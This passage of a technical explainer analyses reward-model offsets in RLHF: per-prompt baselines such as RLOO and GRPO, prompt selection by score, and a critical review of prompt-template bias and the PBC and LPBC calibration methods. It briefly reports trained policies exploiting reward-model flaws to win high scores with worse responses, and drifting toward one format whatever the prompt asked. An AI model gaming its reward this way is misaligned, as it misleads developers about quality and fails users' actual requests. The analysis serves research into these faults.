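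r(x, y) − (1/k) Σ_j r(x, y_j^base).

All k + 1 scores contain the same offset c(x), so subtracting the baseline cancels it exactly. A score of zero now means that a response is as good as the starting policy's average response to this prompt. However, k responses give only a rough estimate of that average, and the error in the estimate acts as a new offset throughout training. If the scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the error has a standard deviation of 1 for k = 1 and 0.45 for k = 5.

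The team trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on dialogue and Reddit summaries. They used GPT-4 to compare the outputs with those of ordinary PPO, and three annotators decided the cases in which GPT-4's verdict was a tie or changed with the order of the responses. The table gives the percentage of prompts won minus the percentage lost.

| Task | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 15.7 | 11.7 | 17.7 |
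| Helpful dialogue | 2.9 | 14.7 | 18.5 |
| Reddit summaries | 3.0 | 15.0 | 28.0 |

With about 100 prompts per task, each margin has a standard error of roughly 7 to 9 points, so the benefit of a larger k is clearest for summaries. The paper also has inconsistencies. Its main results list a margin of 23.0 for helpful dialogue. For summaries with k = 1 and k = 3, the listed percentages, read in the order that fits the other rows, give losses of 3.0 and 15.0 points instead of gains. However, a separate reward model, UltraRM, scored the new method's summaries higher in 74 to 81 per cent of comparisons at every k.

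On a fourth, safety dataset, the margin over PPO was 6.1 points. In further tests with a Mistral model, the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, was almost the same as PPO's (6.90 against 6.88), but the average success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers fell from 11.6 to 4.3 per cent.

It isn't clear that removing offsets caused the gains. PPO already had a critic that could learn them, and the team did not compare the per-prompt mean with a single constant. They also changed the scale of the reward. They stopped dividing by a running standard deviation, which had slowed learning, and multiplied the contrastive reward by

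λ = running mean of r / running mean of the contrastive reward.

This factor makes training depend on the reward model's arbitrary zero level again. If the two running means are 2 and 0.5, λ is 4. Adding 10 to all the reward model's scores does not change the contrastive reward, but it raises λ to 24, so the reward counts six times as much relative to the KL penalty. λ's denominator is also close to zero at the start of training, because the policy is then the same model that wrote the baseline responses.

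Shen and colleagues explain the gains differently, with a theorem for rewards of 0 or 1. It implies that prompts on which the reward model is often wrong have less influence on training. However, the theorem's formula for the expected contrastive reward does not follow from its stated assumptions alone. If the reward model is never wrong, the baseline responses are always bad, and the new responses are good half the time, the expected contrastive reward is 0.5, but the formula gives 0. In any case, subtracting a number fixed before the policy responds does not change the REINFORCE update on average, so the subtraction cannot by itself reduce the influence of unreliable prompts.

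### Group means

Newer algorithms use the current policy's responses to the same prompt as the baseline and need no critic. In RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which Ahmadian and colleagues applied to language models, the policy writes k responses, and each one's baseline is the mean score of the other k − 1:

A_i = r_i − [1/(k − 1)] Σ_{j≠i} r_j.

Every score in the formula includes the same offset, which cancels. The result equals k/(k − 1) times the difference between r_i and the mean of the whole group, so subtracting the group mean instead makes the same correction on a slightly smaller scale. Leaving out response i keeps its own score from influencing its baseline, which makes the estimate unbiased. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists this and the memory saved by dropping the critic among the method's advantages.

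Unlike a contrastive baseline, a group mean adjusts as the policy improves. However, it requires extra sampling during training, and a group whose scores are all equal provides no learning signal. For example, if both sampled responses to prompt A are the worse one, with a score of 2, both advantages are zero, whereas a perfect baseline of 3 would make them −1.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The paper sampled 64 responses per question and noted that relative advantages suit reward models, because these usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. Its own reward model was trained on rule-based judgements of correctness, so this reasoning applies better to RLHF in general than to that experiment. The *DeepSeek-V3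 Technical Report* (2024) used the same formula for the much larger V3 model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because a response's advantage depends entirely on the other responses in its group.

The one informative comparison with a Bradley–Terry reward model does not show a clear benefit from per-prompt baselines. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 prompts, using a reward model trained on about 700,000 preference pairs. Their algorithm drew one response per prompt and normalised over the whole batch, which leaves differences between prompt offsets in the advantages. The resulting model scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark, compared with 46.8 for GRPO and 44.6 for RLOO, both with four responses per prompt. Perhaps the offsets in this reward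 model were small, or the noise averaged out over large batches. The test also varied the number of responses per prompt, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline.

Hu and colleagues also object to group baselines on principle. They argue that a policy that only has to beat its own other responses to a prompt may not learn to achieve a high reward across prompts. This objection is weak for Bradley–Terry scores, because the comparisons do not determine what counts as a high score across prompts. RLOO's baseline also does not change the average update. The objection is stronger against GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which does change it.

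### Dividing by the spread

GRPO subtracts the mean score, which removes the prompt offset, but it also divides by the standard deviation, which removes any factor that multiplies all the gaps between scores. The Bradley–Terry loss depends on that factor, though not on the offset, so GRPO discards information that the raters' choices at least partly determined. Two responses that score 2.05 and 1.95 get advantages of 1 and −1, the same as responses that score 4 and 2, even though the smaller difference may be reward model noise.

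The division also changes what the policy converges to. For a fixed standard deviation σ(x), dividing the reward by σ(x) is equivalent to replacing β with βσ(x) for that prompt. When the responses have similar scores, σ(x) is small, so the KL penalty weakens relative to the score gaps and the policy can move far from the reference policy for a small improvement in reward.

The effect is easiest to calculate when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard deviation of a group's rewards as √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of correct answers. In a group of eight with four correct answers, this is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the advantages. With seven correct, it is 0.33, and the advantages triple. For large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO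 in effect maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p. This weights a small improvement in p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.99.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a question-level difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard questions gain weight relative to the rest. After the division, the squared advantages add up to the same total in every group that isn't unanimous, so evenly split groups lose their lead over lopsided ones but are not outweighed by them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it claims that the formula "nearly whispers" about questions on which the group is evenly split.

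The proposed fix, Dr. GRPO, still subtracts the group mean but no longer divides by the group's standard deviation. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions, it limited the growth in response length and made incorrect answers much shorter. But Dr. GRPO also removes a separate correction for response length, and that change probably accounts for much of the result.

A variant of REINFORCE++ subtracts the group mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This divisor is the same for every prompt, so it doesn't change the prompts' relative weights. On mathematics problems that required Python tools, the variant averaged 24.1 per cent accuracy, against 22.6 for GRPO and 21.9 for PPO. The variant also calculates the KL penalty differently from GRPO, so the division may not explain the whole gain. Hu and colleagues cite another team's larger ablation,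 which used 16,000 GPU-hours and in which batch-level normalisation was slightly better than GRPO's.

### Choosing prompts by their scores

Subtracting a baseline protects the policy update from prompt-dependent bias, but developers may also use reward scores to choose which prompts to train on, where bias in a prompt's average score still matters. Centering each prompt's scores would not help, because every prompt would then have a mean of zero and the means could not be used to rank prompts.

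Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, faced this problem at ByteDance. They added five million prompts to a set of one million, and performance did not improve. Their reward model compared each response with a reference answer and scored it from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning equal quality. For tasks without a known correct answer, a Bradley–Terry model chose the best of several responses from the starting policy as the reference. About 90 per cent of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which would mean that the policy's responses beat even these references. When the researchers inspected the high-scoring responses by hand, they found that many were worse than the references and had exploited flaws in the reward model.

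The team therefore kept only the lowest-scoring 10 per cent of prompts, which were harder and less open to such exploitation. Because score distributions differed between domains such as mathematics and creative writing, the team first normalised the scores within each domain. Suppose mathematics prompts average 0.6 and creative prompts 0.8, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. A mathematics prompt at 0.55 has a lower raw score than a creative prompt at 0.65, but their normalised scores are −0.5 and −1.5, so the creative prompt is selected first.

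Normalisation removes an offset shared by a whole domain but leaves offsets that vary within a domain. It also removes any real difference in difficulty between domains. The full recipe, which also put mathematics and coding prompts early in training, beat the original by 1.1 points on the team's main test set. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation.

The contrastive-reward experiments also compare reward levels across prompts. Shen, Zhang and colleagues split prompts by the average score of the starting policy's responses and found that their method helped more on the low-scoring half, which they called challenging. A prompt's offset cancels when measuring improvement on that prompt, but it still affects which half the prompt falls into, so some of the "challenging" prompts may just have had low offsets.

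### A format preference survives the subtraction

In the earlier example of a reward model that takes 3 points off every limerick, the three limericks score −0.5, −2.0 and −2.5, and the prose paragraph scores 0.0. The group mean is −1.25, so the prose has an advantage of +1.25 and the best limerick has +0.75. Without the bias, the prose would have had −1.0 and the best limerick +1.5. The baseline removes any offset that all four responses share, but the 3-point penalty applies only to the limericks, so training now favours the response that ignored the request.

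More samples would not help, because the bias also changes the best policy. Unlike a prompt offset, a penalty of 3 on limericks appears only in the limericks' terms of Z(x). It multiplies the odds of prose over any limerick by e^(3/β), which is about 20 when β is 1.

The group mean also changes as the policy changes. Once three of four sampled responses are prose with a score of 0.0 and the fourth is the best limerick, the mean is −0.125 and the limerick's advantage is −0.375, so the update makes even the best limerick less likely. GRPO would divide this advantage by the group's standard deviation of 0.22, giving −1.73.

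## A creative-writing reward model that favoured one format

The reward model that penalises limericks is an invented example, but Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), a team from Skywork AI and three universities, met a similar problem in practice. When they used RLHF to train language models for commercial products, the models drifted towards one format whatever the prompt requested. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they blamed the reward model and named the cause prompt-template bias. They do not identify the products or the format, or report how often this happened, so the observation explains why they investigated the bias but is weak evidence that it exists.

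### A dataset with one format per prompt

To study the bias, the team built a dataset called RM-Template, in which each prompt asks for a piece of writing on a given theme in a particular format. The dataset has about 50,000 prompt–response pairs in 20 format categories, including tech articles, advertisements, personal reflections, dated records of events and poems, so "format" here means genre and tone more than layout. The reward model read at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so a "tech article" is a paragraph or so in the style of one.

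The reward model started from Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2023. The team adjusted all of its weights in a single pass over the training data. Llama 2 is now old, and none of the 21 scorers that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared in October 2026 was built on it. The algebra of the Bradley–Terry loss is the same for newer models, but the size of any bias may be quite different.

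### How an offset attaches to a format

The collected responses can be arranged in a table with a row for each of the 20 formats a prompt can request and a column for each of the 20 formats a response can have. They fill only the 20 diagonal cells, where the two formats match. Raters compare responses within a cell, so their choices do not determine how scores in one cell should compare with scores in another. The other 380 cells are empty. They would hold what Wang and colleagues call marginal samples, which are pieces on the requested theme in a format the prompt did not ask for.

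The reward model will still give an off-format response a score. It reads the prompt and the response as one continuous text, and part of the feature vector h(x, y) may reflect the response's format:

h(x, y) = p(x) + t(y) + q(x, y),

where t(y) depends on the response's format, and p(x) and q(x, y) are the prompt's part and the remainder, as before. Two journal entries have the same t(y), so w · t(y) cancels from their reward gap just as w · p(x) does.

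Like w · p(x), this term can still be large, because of the initial weights or as a by-product of other learning. For example, if raters reward precise wording in letters and briefs, and the features for precision are also active throughout tech articles, every tech article will score higher. A bias toward lists or bold text can arise more directly, because some training pairs compare a response that has the pattern with one that doesn't. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) measured how often this happens.

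Whether the offset comes from p(x) or from t(y) matters only once the policy writes its own responses. If a prompt asks for a brief and the policy writes an academic paper, p(x) stays the same but t(y) takes the value for a paper. If that value is high, the optimiser makes such responses more likely.

Wang and colleagues argue that the offset will probably depend on the response as well as the prompt, because a network that reads the whole sequence has difficulty learning a term that depends only on the prompt. This is plausible, but they did no experiment to test it. On the other hand, the prompt names the format explicitly, often in a single word, which gives the network an easy feature on which to base a prompt offset.

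RM-Template may also not keep format as constant as the argument requires. The paper illustrates the method with a prompt for a scientific essay on artificial intelligence. The rejected response is about a cat's growing curiosity about a robotic vacuum cleaner, and it reads more like a diary than an essay. This pair may be only an illustration. But if many real pairs resemble it, some comparisons teach the model to give the wrong format a lower score, and training constrains the offset more than the theory implies.

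### The average response

For an ordinary prompt offset, Wang and colleagues write r(x, y) = r′(x, y) + C(x), where r′ is the score without the offset. They then replace C(x) with a term that also depends on what the collected responses have in common:

r(x, ȳ) = r′(x, ȳ) + C(x, ȳ), where ȳ = (1/N) Σ y⁽ⁱ⁾.

Here y⁽¹⁾ to y⁽ᴺ⁾ are the collected responses to x, and ȳ is their "average response", which represents characteristics they share, such as the form of an academic paper. C(x, ȳ) is the prompt-template bias, which the loss does not constrain because all the responses that raters compare share ȳ. If the collected responses have nothing in common, C(x, ȳ) reduces to an ordinary prompt offset.

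Diverse responses help because raters then compare formats. When a poem and a journal entry answer the same prompt, their format offsets no longer cancel, and the raters' choice raises or lowers the difference between them. But that pair gives no direct evidence about advertisements. Two responses to one prompt will also nearly always share a language, a topic and a rough length, and the model could learn an offset for any of these. Even with diverse responses, the model may learn to prefer poems whatever the prompt, rather than to score responses by how well they fit the request.

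A more basic problem with the formula is that it uses an average response, and texts such as poems have no defined average. One repair is to average the vectors h(x, y⁽ⁱ⁾) instead. Because the score is w · h, the score of the average vector is the average score of the N responses. However, this gives a number only for a prompt paired with its own collected responses, which is the diagonal of the table. The argument about policy training depends on the offset of an academic paper under a prompt that asks for a brief, and the data contain no academic papers collected for such a prompt.

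The same idea can be stated without the average. Let C(g, f) be the offset when the prompt requests format g and the response has format f. The offset is a prompt offset if it is the same for every f in a row of the table, and a prompt-template bias if it varies within a row. Only the diagonal entries C(g, g) affect the scores of the collected responses, so we couldn't tell from such responses which of the two a model has, however many we collected.

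### When an academic paper beats the requested brief

Wang and colleagues use the example of a prompt x_a that asks for an academic paper on theme a, and a prompt x_b that asks for a brief on theme b. Let y_b be a brief on theme b, as requested, and let y_ab be an academic paper on theme b. Under prompt x_b, the paper outranks the brief if

r′(x_b, y_ab) + C(x_b, ȳ_a) > r′(x_b, y_b) + C(x_b, ȳ_b).

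In other words, the paper wins if its advantage in offset is larger than the brief's advantage in the score without offsets.

Suppose academic papers written for paper prompts have an offset of 4 and briefs written for brief prompts have an offset of 1. Without offsets, the brief on theme b would score 1.0 and the paper 0.8. With offsets, which one scores higher depends on what the offset is attached to.

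| Offset attached to | Requested brief | Off-format paper | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 1.0 + 1 = 2.0 | 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 | Brief |
| The response's format | 1.0 + 1 = 2.0 | 0.8 + 4 = 4.8 | Paper |

The two models have the same training loss, and mixtures of them are also possible. If a fraction s of the 3-point difference between the offsets follows the response's format, the paper scores 1.8 + 3s and wins when s exceeds about 7 per cent.

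That threshold is low because the two scores without offsets are close. Wang and colleagues assume they are close because both texts describe theme b and have similar meanings. But the user asked for a brief, and a model that had learned to follow such requests would score the paper well below the brief. If the paper's score without the offset were −1.0, s would have to exceed 67 per cent. The assumption may still be right for a model trained on RM-Template, since comparisons within one format do not teach it to penalise the wrong format. In that case the model has a second defect besides the offset, because even without offsets the requested brief would win by only 0.2.

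The other assumption, that papers have a larger offset than briefs under a brief prompt, is harder to accept. Wang and colleagues consider it "highly likely" because papers under paper prompts have a much larger offset than briefs under brief prompts. But if the offset depends only on the prompt, papers and briefs have the same offset under a brief prompt, however large that difference is. The inequality correctly describes how a misranking could happen, but whether it does happen has to be tested.

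### Scores from the uncalibrated model

The first piece of evidence comes from RM-Template's validation set, where the reward model trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss gave tech articles a far higher mean score than other format categories.

This confirms that score levels can differ greatly between categories, but not that the model misranks responses to any one prompt. The tech articles in this set answer prompts that asked for tech articles, so a harmless prompt offset would raise their mean in the same way, as would better writing in that category. Wang and colleagues assume that mean scores would be similar across categories without bias, but no rater compared a tech article with a poem, so the data can't show what the right difference would be.

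The second test did use off-format responses. The team had GPT-4 respond to prompts from the validation set in several formats, then used the reward model to rank the responses to each prompt. They published three of these rankings, for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, a journal entry about an evening under the stars, and a researcher's reflection on their experiences with AI. The table marks the format that best matches each request.

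| Format of the response | Healthy-eating advertisement | Stargazing journal | AI reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech article | −3.01 | −8.18 | −1.02 |
| Advertisement | −3.15 (requested) | −7.94 | −4.21 |
| Personal insight | −7.50 | −6.37 | −1.35 (requested) |
| Dated record | −7.88 | −6.04 (requested) | −4.39 |
| Poem | −8.50 | −5.87 | −3.88 |

Before the team's calibration, the requested format always ranks second. A tech article beats the advertisement and the reflection, and a poem beats the journal entry. After calibration, the requested format always ranks first.

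The margins are small: 0.14 for the advertisement, 0.17 for the journal and 0.33 for the reflection. With these margins, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that raters would prefer the off-format response 53, 54 and 58 per cent of the time. Best-of-n would return the wrong response however small the margin. Even a near tie could matter in policy training, depending on the KL penalty. With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.14 multiplies the odds of the tech article over the advertisement by about 4 in the optimal policy.

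Near ties are also the rankings most likely to change after retraining. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a reward model repeatedly with the same configuration, the runs disagreed on the order of 15 to 19 per cent of pairs of responses to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues give a single score for each response in their rankings, so a different random seed might have put the advertisement first.

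### How far the three rankings support the explanation

The AI reflection is the most convincing of the three examples. The user is a researcher who wants to write about their own experiences. The winning tech article surveys smart homes, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis and contains nothing personal, while the second-place response is a first-person account of working in the field. Here the model does seem to have given the top score to a text that ignores the request.

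The healthy-eating example is less clear, because the "tech article" promotes a product. It introduces the Smart Health Plate as "your personal nutrition analysis expert" and lists its benefits. A human rater could easily accept it as an advertisement, and might even prefer it.

The stargazing example doesn't fit a general bonus for tech articles, since the tech article comes last. Relative to the mean of the five scores for each prompt, the tech article scores +3.00 for healthy eating, +1.95 for AI and −1.30 for stargazing. A fixed bonus would add the same amount each time, so something else must account for the 4.3-point range. One possible cause is the content, as the stargazing tech article is about a new generation of space telescopes and never mentions the user's evening. Content may also explain part of the other two rankings, since the AI prompt is about a technology and the winning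 response to the healthy-eating prompt describes a gadget.

C(x, ȳ) can fit all of this because it can take a different value for every combination of prompt and template. But a term this flexible would fit any ranking, including the correct one. The explanation becomes testable only if the bias towards a format is roughly the same size across many prompts that request the same thing, and three prompts with three different requests can't show that.

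Reward models also misjudge creative writing for reasons unrelated to the requested format. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced a test with 1,800 pairs of creative texts in eight genres. Both texts in each pair were free of errors and similar in length, and human annotators had chosen the better one. Reward models that turn a text directly into a score agreed with the annotators on only 52.7 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. A model this unreliable will often score the worse text slightly higher. It may also give too little weight to the prompt as a whole, which *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes as a general fault of existing reward models.

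Three examples can't establish an error rate either. If they were a random sample, three errors out of three would put the true rate above 37 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The team drew prompts at random, but the paper presents these rankings as showcases and doesn't report on how many prompts the uncalibrated model ranked the requested format first.

The drift in the trained policies has even less support. Wang and colleagues trained policies with PPO on RM-Static, a general dialogue dataset, and measured abilities such as factual knowledge, reading comprehension and reasoning. They did not measure how often a policy wrote in a format the user had not requested.

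### Labels for off-format responses

The evidence lacks human comparisons between responses in the requested format and responses to the same prompts in other formats. With a few hundred prompts for each requested format, a researcher could calculate how often the reward model disagrees with the raters and which formats benefit. If tech articles carry a large offset, they should outscore responses in the requested format more often than off-format poems or advertisements do, across many themes.

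Retraining the reward model with different seeds would help to identify the cause of the bias. If it comes from random initial weights, the retrained models should favour different formats. If it is a by-product of what raters rewarded elsewhere, most of the models should favour the same format. In either case, adding labelled comparisons between formats to the training data should reduce the bias.

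Collecting the labels can be difficult. *RewardBench 2* (2025) points out that when responses must satisfy a precise constraint, it is unclear whether a poor response that meets the constraint is better than a good one that misses it. The benchmark therefore takes all the responses to a prompt from the same language model, so that their quality is similar. Wang and colleagues' rankings have the same strength, because GPT-4 wrote every response.

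Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, show how such labelling can work on a larger scale. They split each of 842 instructions into separate constraints, including some on format and style, and checked whether each response met each constraint. Human annotators did this wherever a program could not. One response counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. Two annotators then had to confirm each preference, a step that removed more than a quarter of the preferences.

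Dedicated reward models did badly on this test, which measured Kendall's correlation between the model's ranking and the human one (1 is perfect agreement, and guessing gives around 0). The best dedicated reward model reached 0.133, while Gemini 3 Flash, a general language model that compared the responses in pairs, reached 0.513. Newer reward models often fail to give the top rank to the response that follows the instructions. But the score combines format with many other constraints, such as content and length, so it doesn't show how much of the failure is due to format.

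*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is the closest existing benchmark to the test that RM-Template needs. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differ in style, such as in formality, technicality and level of detail. A language model then wrote four versions of the prompt, each making a different response the right choice. In one task, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits a request for precise legal wording, and a casual explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Each response therefore has the right style for one prompt and the wrong style for the other three, which fills the cells that RM-Template leaves empty.

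In this design, a reward model that ranked the four responses in the same order for every prompt would choose the right one for exactly a quarter of the prompts and get half of the pairwise comparisons right. The best dedicated reward model, built on Qwen3-8B, chose the right response 49.16 per cent of the time and got 69.97 per cent of the comparisons right. On writing tasks the figures were 45.19 and 67.69 per cent. So the Qwen3-8B model, which is much newer than Llama-2-7B, does respond to the requested style, but it still gives the highest score to an off-style response about half the time.

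RMGAP provides limited evidence about prompt-template bias. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and people inspected only a random 20 per cent of the tasks. The responses within a task differ in style, whereas an advertisement and a poem are different kinds of text. Accuracy alone does not show whether the errors favour one style, but a researcher could check this without new labels by counting how often the model ranks the same response first under all four prompts. A high count would show that the model prefers certain styles regardless of the prompt. To find out whether the model learned this preference from raters or developed it because some comparisons were missing from its training data, the researcher would also need to know which styles were paired in that data.

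## Estimating the offset with a second output head

Wang and colleagues propose Prompt Bias Calibration (PBC) to remove prompt-template bias. They add a second output to the reward model and train it to predict the average score for a prompt. The developer then subtracts this prediction from every score during policy training. An extended version, LPBC, also corrects for response length.

### A head that predicts a prompt's average score

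A language model turns each token of its input into a vector. In a left-to-right model such as Llama-2-7B, this vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. An ordinary reward model applies a linear layer, called a head, to the vector for the last token of the response. PBC applies another linear head to h_p(x), the vector for the last token of the prompt:

C(x) = u · h_p(x),

where u is a list of trainable weights. The network computes h_p(x) anyway, so the second head adds almost no cost.

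A penalty pulls both scores of each training pair towards C(x):

L_c = E[(r(x, y⁺) − C(x))² + (r(x, y⁻) − C(x))²].

The full loss is L(r) + η_c L_c, where L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss and η_c is the weight of the penalty, 0.05 in the main experiments. During policy training, the reward is

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − C(x).

Wang and colleagues expect two benefits besides removing bias. C(x) gives the network a training signal before the response begins, which may help it focus on the differences between responses. Subtracting C(x) should also make PPO less noisy, as other per-prompt baselines do.

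### What the equations imply

Wang and colleagues do not work out how this loss affects the scores. The consequences below are deductions from their equations.

The head's input ends where the response begins, so C(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, and subtracting it cannot reorder them. The offset does not depend on the format of the response, although the paper's notation for it, C(x, ȳ), suggests that it does. If a prompt asks for a limerick, the head can learn what limericks usually score, but it subtracts that amount from every response to the prompt, whether or not the response is a limerick.

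A prose paragraph that already outscores the limericks therefore still outscores them, as it did after a group mean was subtracted. If a PBC model ranks responses to one prompt differently from a plain model, training must have produced a different r.

The penalty does change training. With m for the mean of a pair's two scores and d for the gap between them,

(r⁺ − C)² + (r⁻ − C)² = d²/2 + 2(m − C)².

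If C could fit each prompt freely, it would equal m, and the penalty would be half the squared reward gap. Scores of 4 and 2, for example, give C = 3 and a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The penalty would then shrink the gap without changing the mean, while the squared-sum penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues does the reverse.

This gives each gap d a finite target because the combined loss, log(1 + e^(−d)) + η_c d²/2, has a minimum, unlike the Bradley–Terry loss alone. For η_c = 0.05, the minimum is at a gap of about 2.1, where the model gives the chosen response an 89 per cent chance of winning. For η_c = 0.01 and 0.1, the minimum is at gaps of about 3.4 and 1.6, respectively. Smaller gaps also make the KL penalty relatively stronger during policy training.

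The prompt offset is still undetermined, because adding the same a(x) to both r and C leaves every gap, every r − C, and therefore the total loss unchanged. The calibrated reward r′ does have a definite level, since a perfectly fitted C gives each training pair a mean r′ of zero. As with the squared-sum penalty, this level is a convention and contains no information about quality.

A linear head can't fit every prompt, however, so the term 2(m − C)² does not vanish. Suppose prompt A's pair scores 4 and 2 and prompt B's pair scores −2 and −4. If C can take a separate value for each prompt, the penalty is 2 for each pair. If the head can only output one value for both prompts, the best value is 0, and the penalty is 20 for each pair. Training can then lower the loss by bringing the two means closer together. The real head falls between these two cases. Wang and colleagues trained for a single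 pass over the data, so for most prompts the head has to predict C from what it learned on other prompts. The penalty pulls the prompt's scores towards that prediction, and so also smooths scores across prompts.

Smoothing could weaken prompt-template bias, but it might not. Suppose tech articles score 3 points too high because of their format. Training can lower their mean by 3 points either by removing the bonus for the format or by subtracting 3 points whenever the prompt asks for a tech article. Both solutions give the collected responses the same scores, but with the second, a tech article written for a journal prompt would still score 3 points too high.

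### ODIN's separate heads for quality and length

LPBC builds on a method for a different fault, the liking for long answers that reward models learn from raters. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, split the score into a quality part and a length part, r = r_Q + r_L. Two linear heads on the same final vector produce the two parts. The Bradley–Terry loss uses their sum, and an additional loss pushes them apart:

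L_len = |ρ(r_Q, len)| − ρ(r_L, len).

Here len is the number of tokens in the response and ρ is the Pearson correlation over a training batch. The loss is lowest when the quality part has no correlation with length and the length part has a correlation of 1. A further penalty, |W_Q · W_L|, makes the weights of the two heads orthogonal. Setting W_Q = 0 would easily satisfy both additions, so the method fixes the size of each head's weights separately from their direction. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses r_Q as the reward.

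Chen and colleagues tested this on Vicuna-7B with about 22,000 comparisons. Kendall's rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent. Accuracy rose from 39.3 to 45.4 per cent when the rejected response was longer, but fell from 86.8 to 82.4 per cent when the chosen response was longer. Policies trained with the quality head also got better GPT-4 ratings than other policies with the same average response length, and eight student raters agreed. Matching the lengths matters because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers.

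### Correcting for length and prompt together

LPBC puts two heads at the end of the response, for r_Q and r_L, and two at the end of the prompt, for their offsets C_Q and C_L. The length loss then uses the calibrated scores:

L_l = ρ(r_Q − C_Q, len) − ρ(r_L − C_L, len).

The total loss is L(r) + η_c L_c + η_l L_l, with both weights at 0.05 in the main experiments.

This formula lacks ODIN's absolute value around the first correlation. Taken literally, it is lowest when quality and length have a correlation of −1, so minimizing it encourages a bias towards short responses instead of removing the bias towards long ones. The omission may be a misprint. The estimated correlation is also noisy. If quality and length are unrelated, its standard deviation is about 0.09 with 128 responses and about 0.18 with 32. Chen and colleagues used batches of 128. *RRM* (2024), which trained an ODIN model for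 comparison, used the same size to keep the correlation stable. Wang and colleagues used 32.

Subtracting the offset is useful here because a correlation over a batch compares scores across prompts, and prompt offsets can distort it. Their paper doesn't state this reason explicitly. In this invented example, the longer response to each prompt scores 1 point more than the shorter one, and prompt B has an offset of −0.2.

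| Response | Length | Score | Score minus prompt mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, shorter | 100 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| A, longer | 120 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B, shorter | 200 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| B, longer | 220 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The correlation between length and score is exactly zero, so a length loss calculated from all four responses would correct nothing. Subtracting each prompt's mean score raises the correlation to 0.20. Subtracting each prompt's mean length as well would raise it to 1, but LPBC does not do this. ODIN's published loss is even more sensitive to offsets because it calculates the correlation separately for chosen and rejected responses, so most of the responses it compares answer different prompts.

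Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that shifting every score for a prompt by the same amount can change measures of how much a reward depends on a feature, even though it doesn't change the optimal policy. They found a practical case in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), which corrects a finished reward model so that its scores have almost no correlation with length. When they applied this correction to five reward models, the average absolute correlation over the pooled responses to all AlpacaEval prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four most advanced models all ended up favouring shorter responses, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before.

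### The calibrated rankings

On RM-Template, PBC brought the mean scores of the format categories closer together, and the high mean for tech articles moved towards the others. The loss directly encourages this change, so the result shows that training worked as intended, but not that the new levels are right.

The rankings of off-format responses are a better test. The table gives the scores from Wang and colleagues for the three prompts discussed earlier, with the requested format in bold.

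| Format of the response | Healthy eating, PBC | Healthy eating, LPBC | Stargazing, PBC | Stargazing, LPBC | AI reflection, PBC | AI reflection, LPBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech article | −5.76 | 2.51 | −7.43 | −4.94 | −5.61 | −7.28 |
| Advertisement | **−4.19** | **4.48** | −7.57 | −4.71 | −7.60 | −9.34 |
| Personal insight | −6.83 | 0.50 | −7.53 | −2.32 | **−4.45** | **−6.03** |
| Dated record | −6.52 | −0.61 | **−5.03** | **0.37** | −7.14 | −10.51 |
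| Poem | −5.92 | 2.28 | −6.22 | −0.26 | −6.97 | −8.97 |

Both methods rank the requested format first for all three prompts. The plain model scores it 0.14 to 0.33 points below the winner, whereas PBC scores it 1.16 to 1.57 points above the runner-up and LPBC 0.63 to 1.97 points above.

Since subtraction can't reorder responses, the new rankings must come from the new training runs. PBC reversed 9 of the 30 pairs of responses and LPBC reversed 5. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that plain retraining reordered 15 to 19 per cent of pairs, which would be about 5 of 30. Random variation could therefore explain how many pairs changed, at least for LPBC, but it explains less well why every first place changed in the right direction. If each first place were a coin toss between the top two responses, one retrained model would get all three right one time in eight, and two independent models would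 both do so one time in 64. But Wang and colleagues chose these prompts as showcases, so even these odds overstate the evidence for the two methods. They could settle the question by training several plain and several PBC models and counting how often each kind ranks the requested format first.

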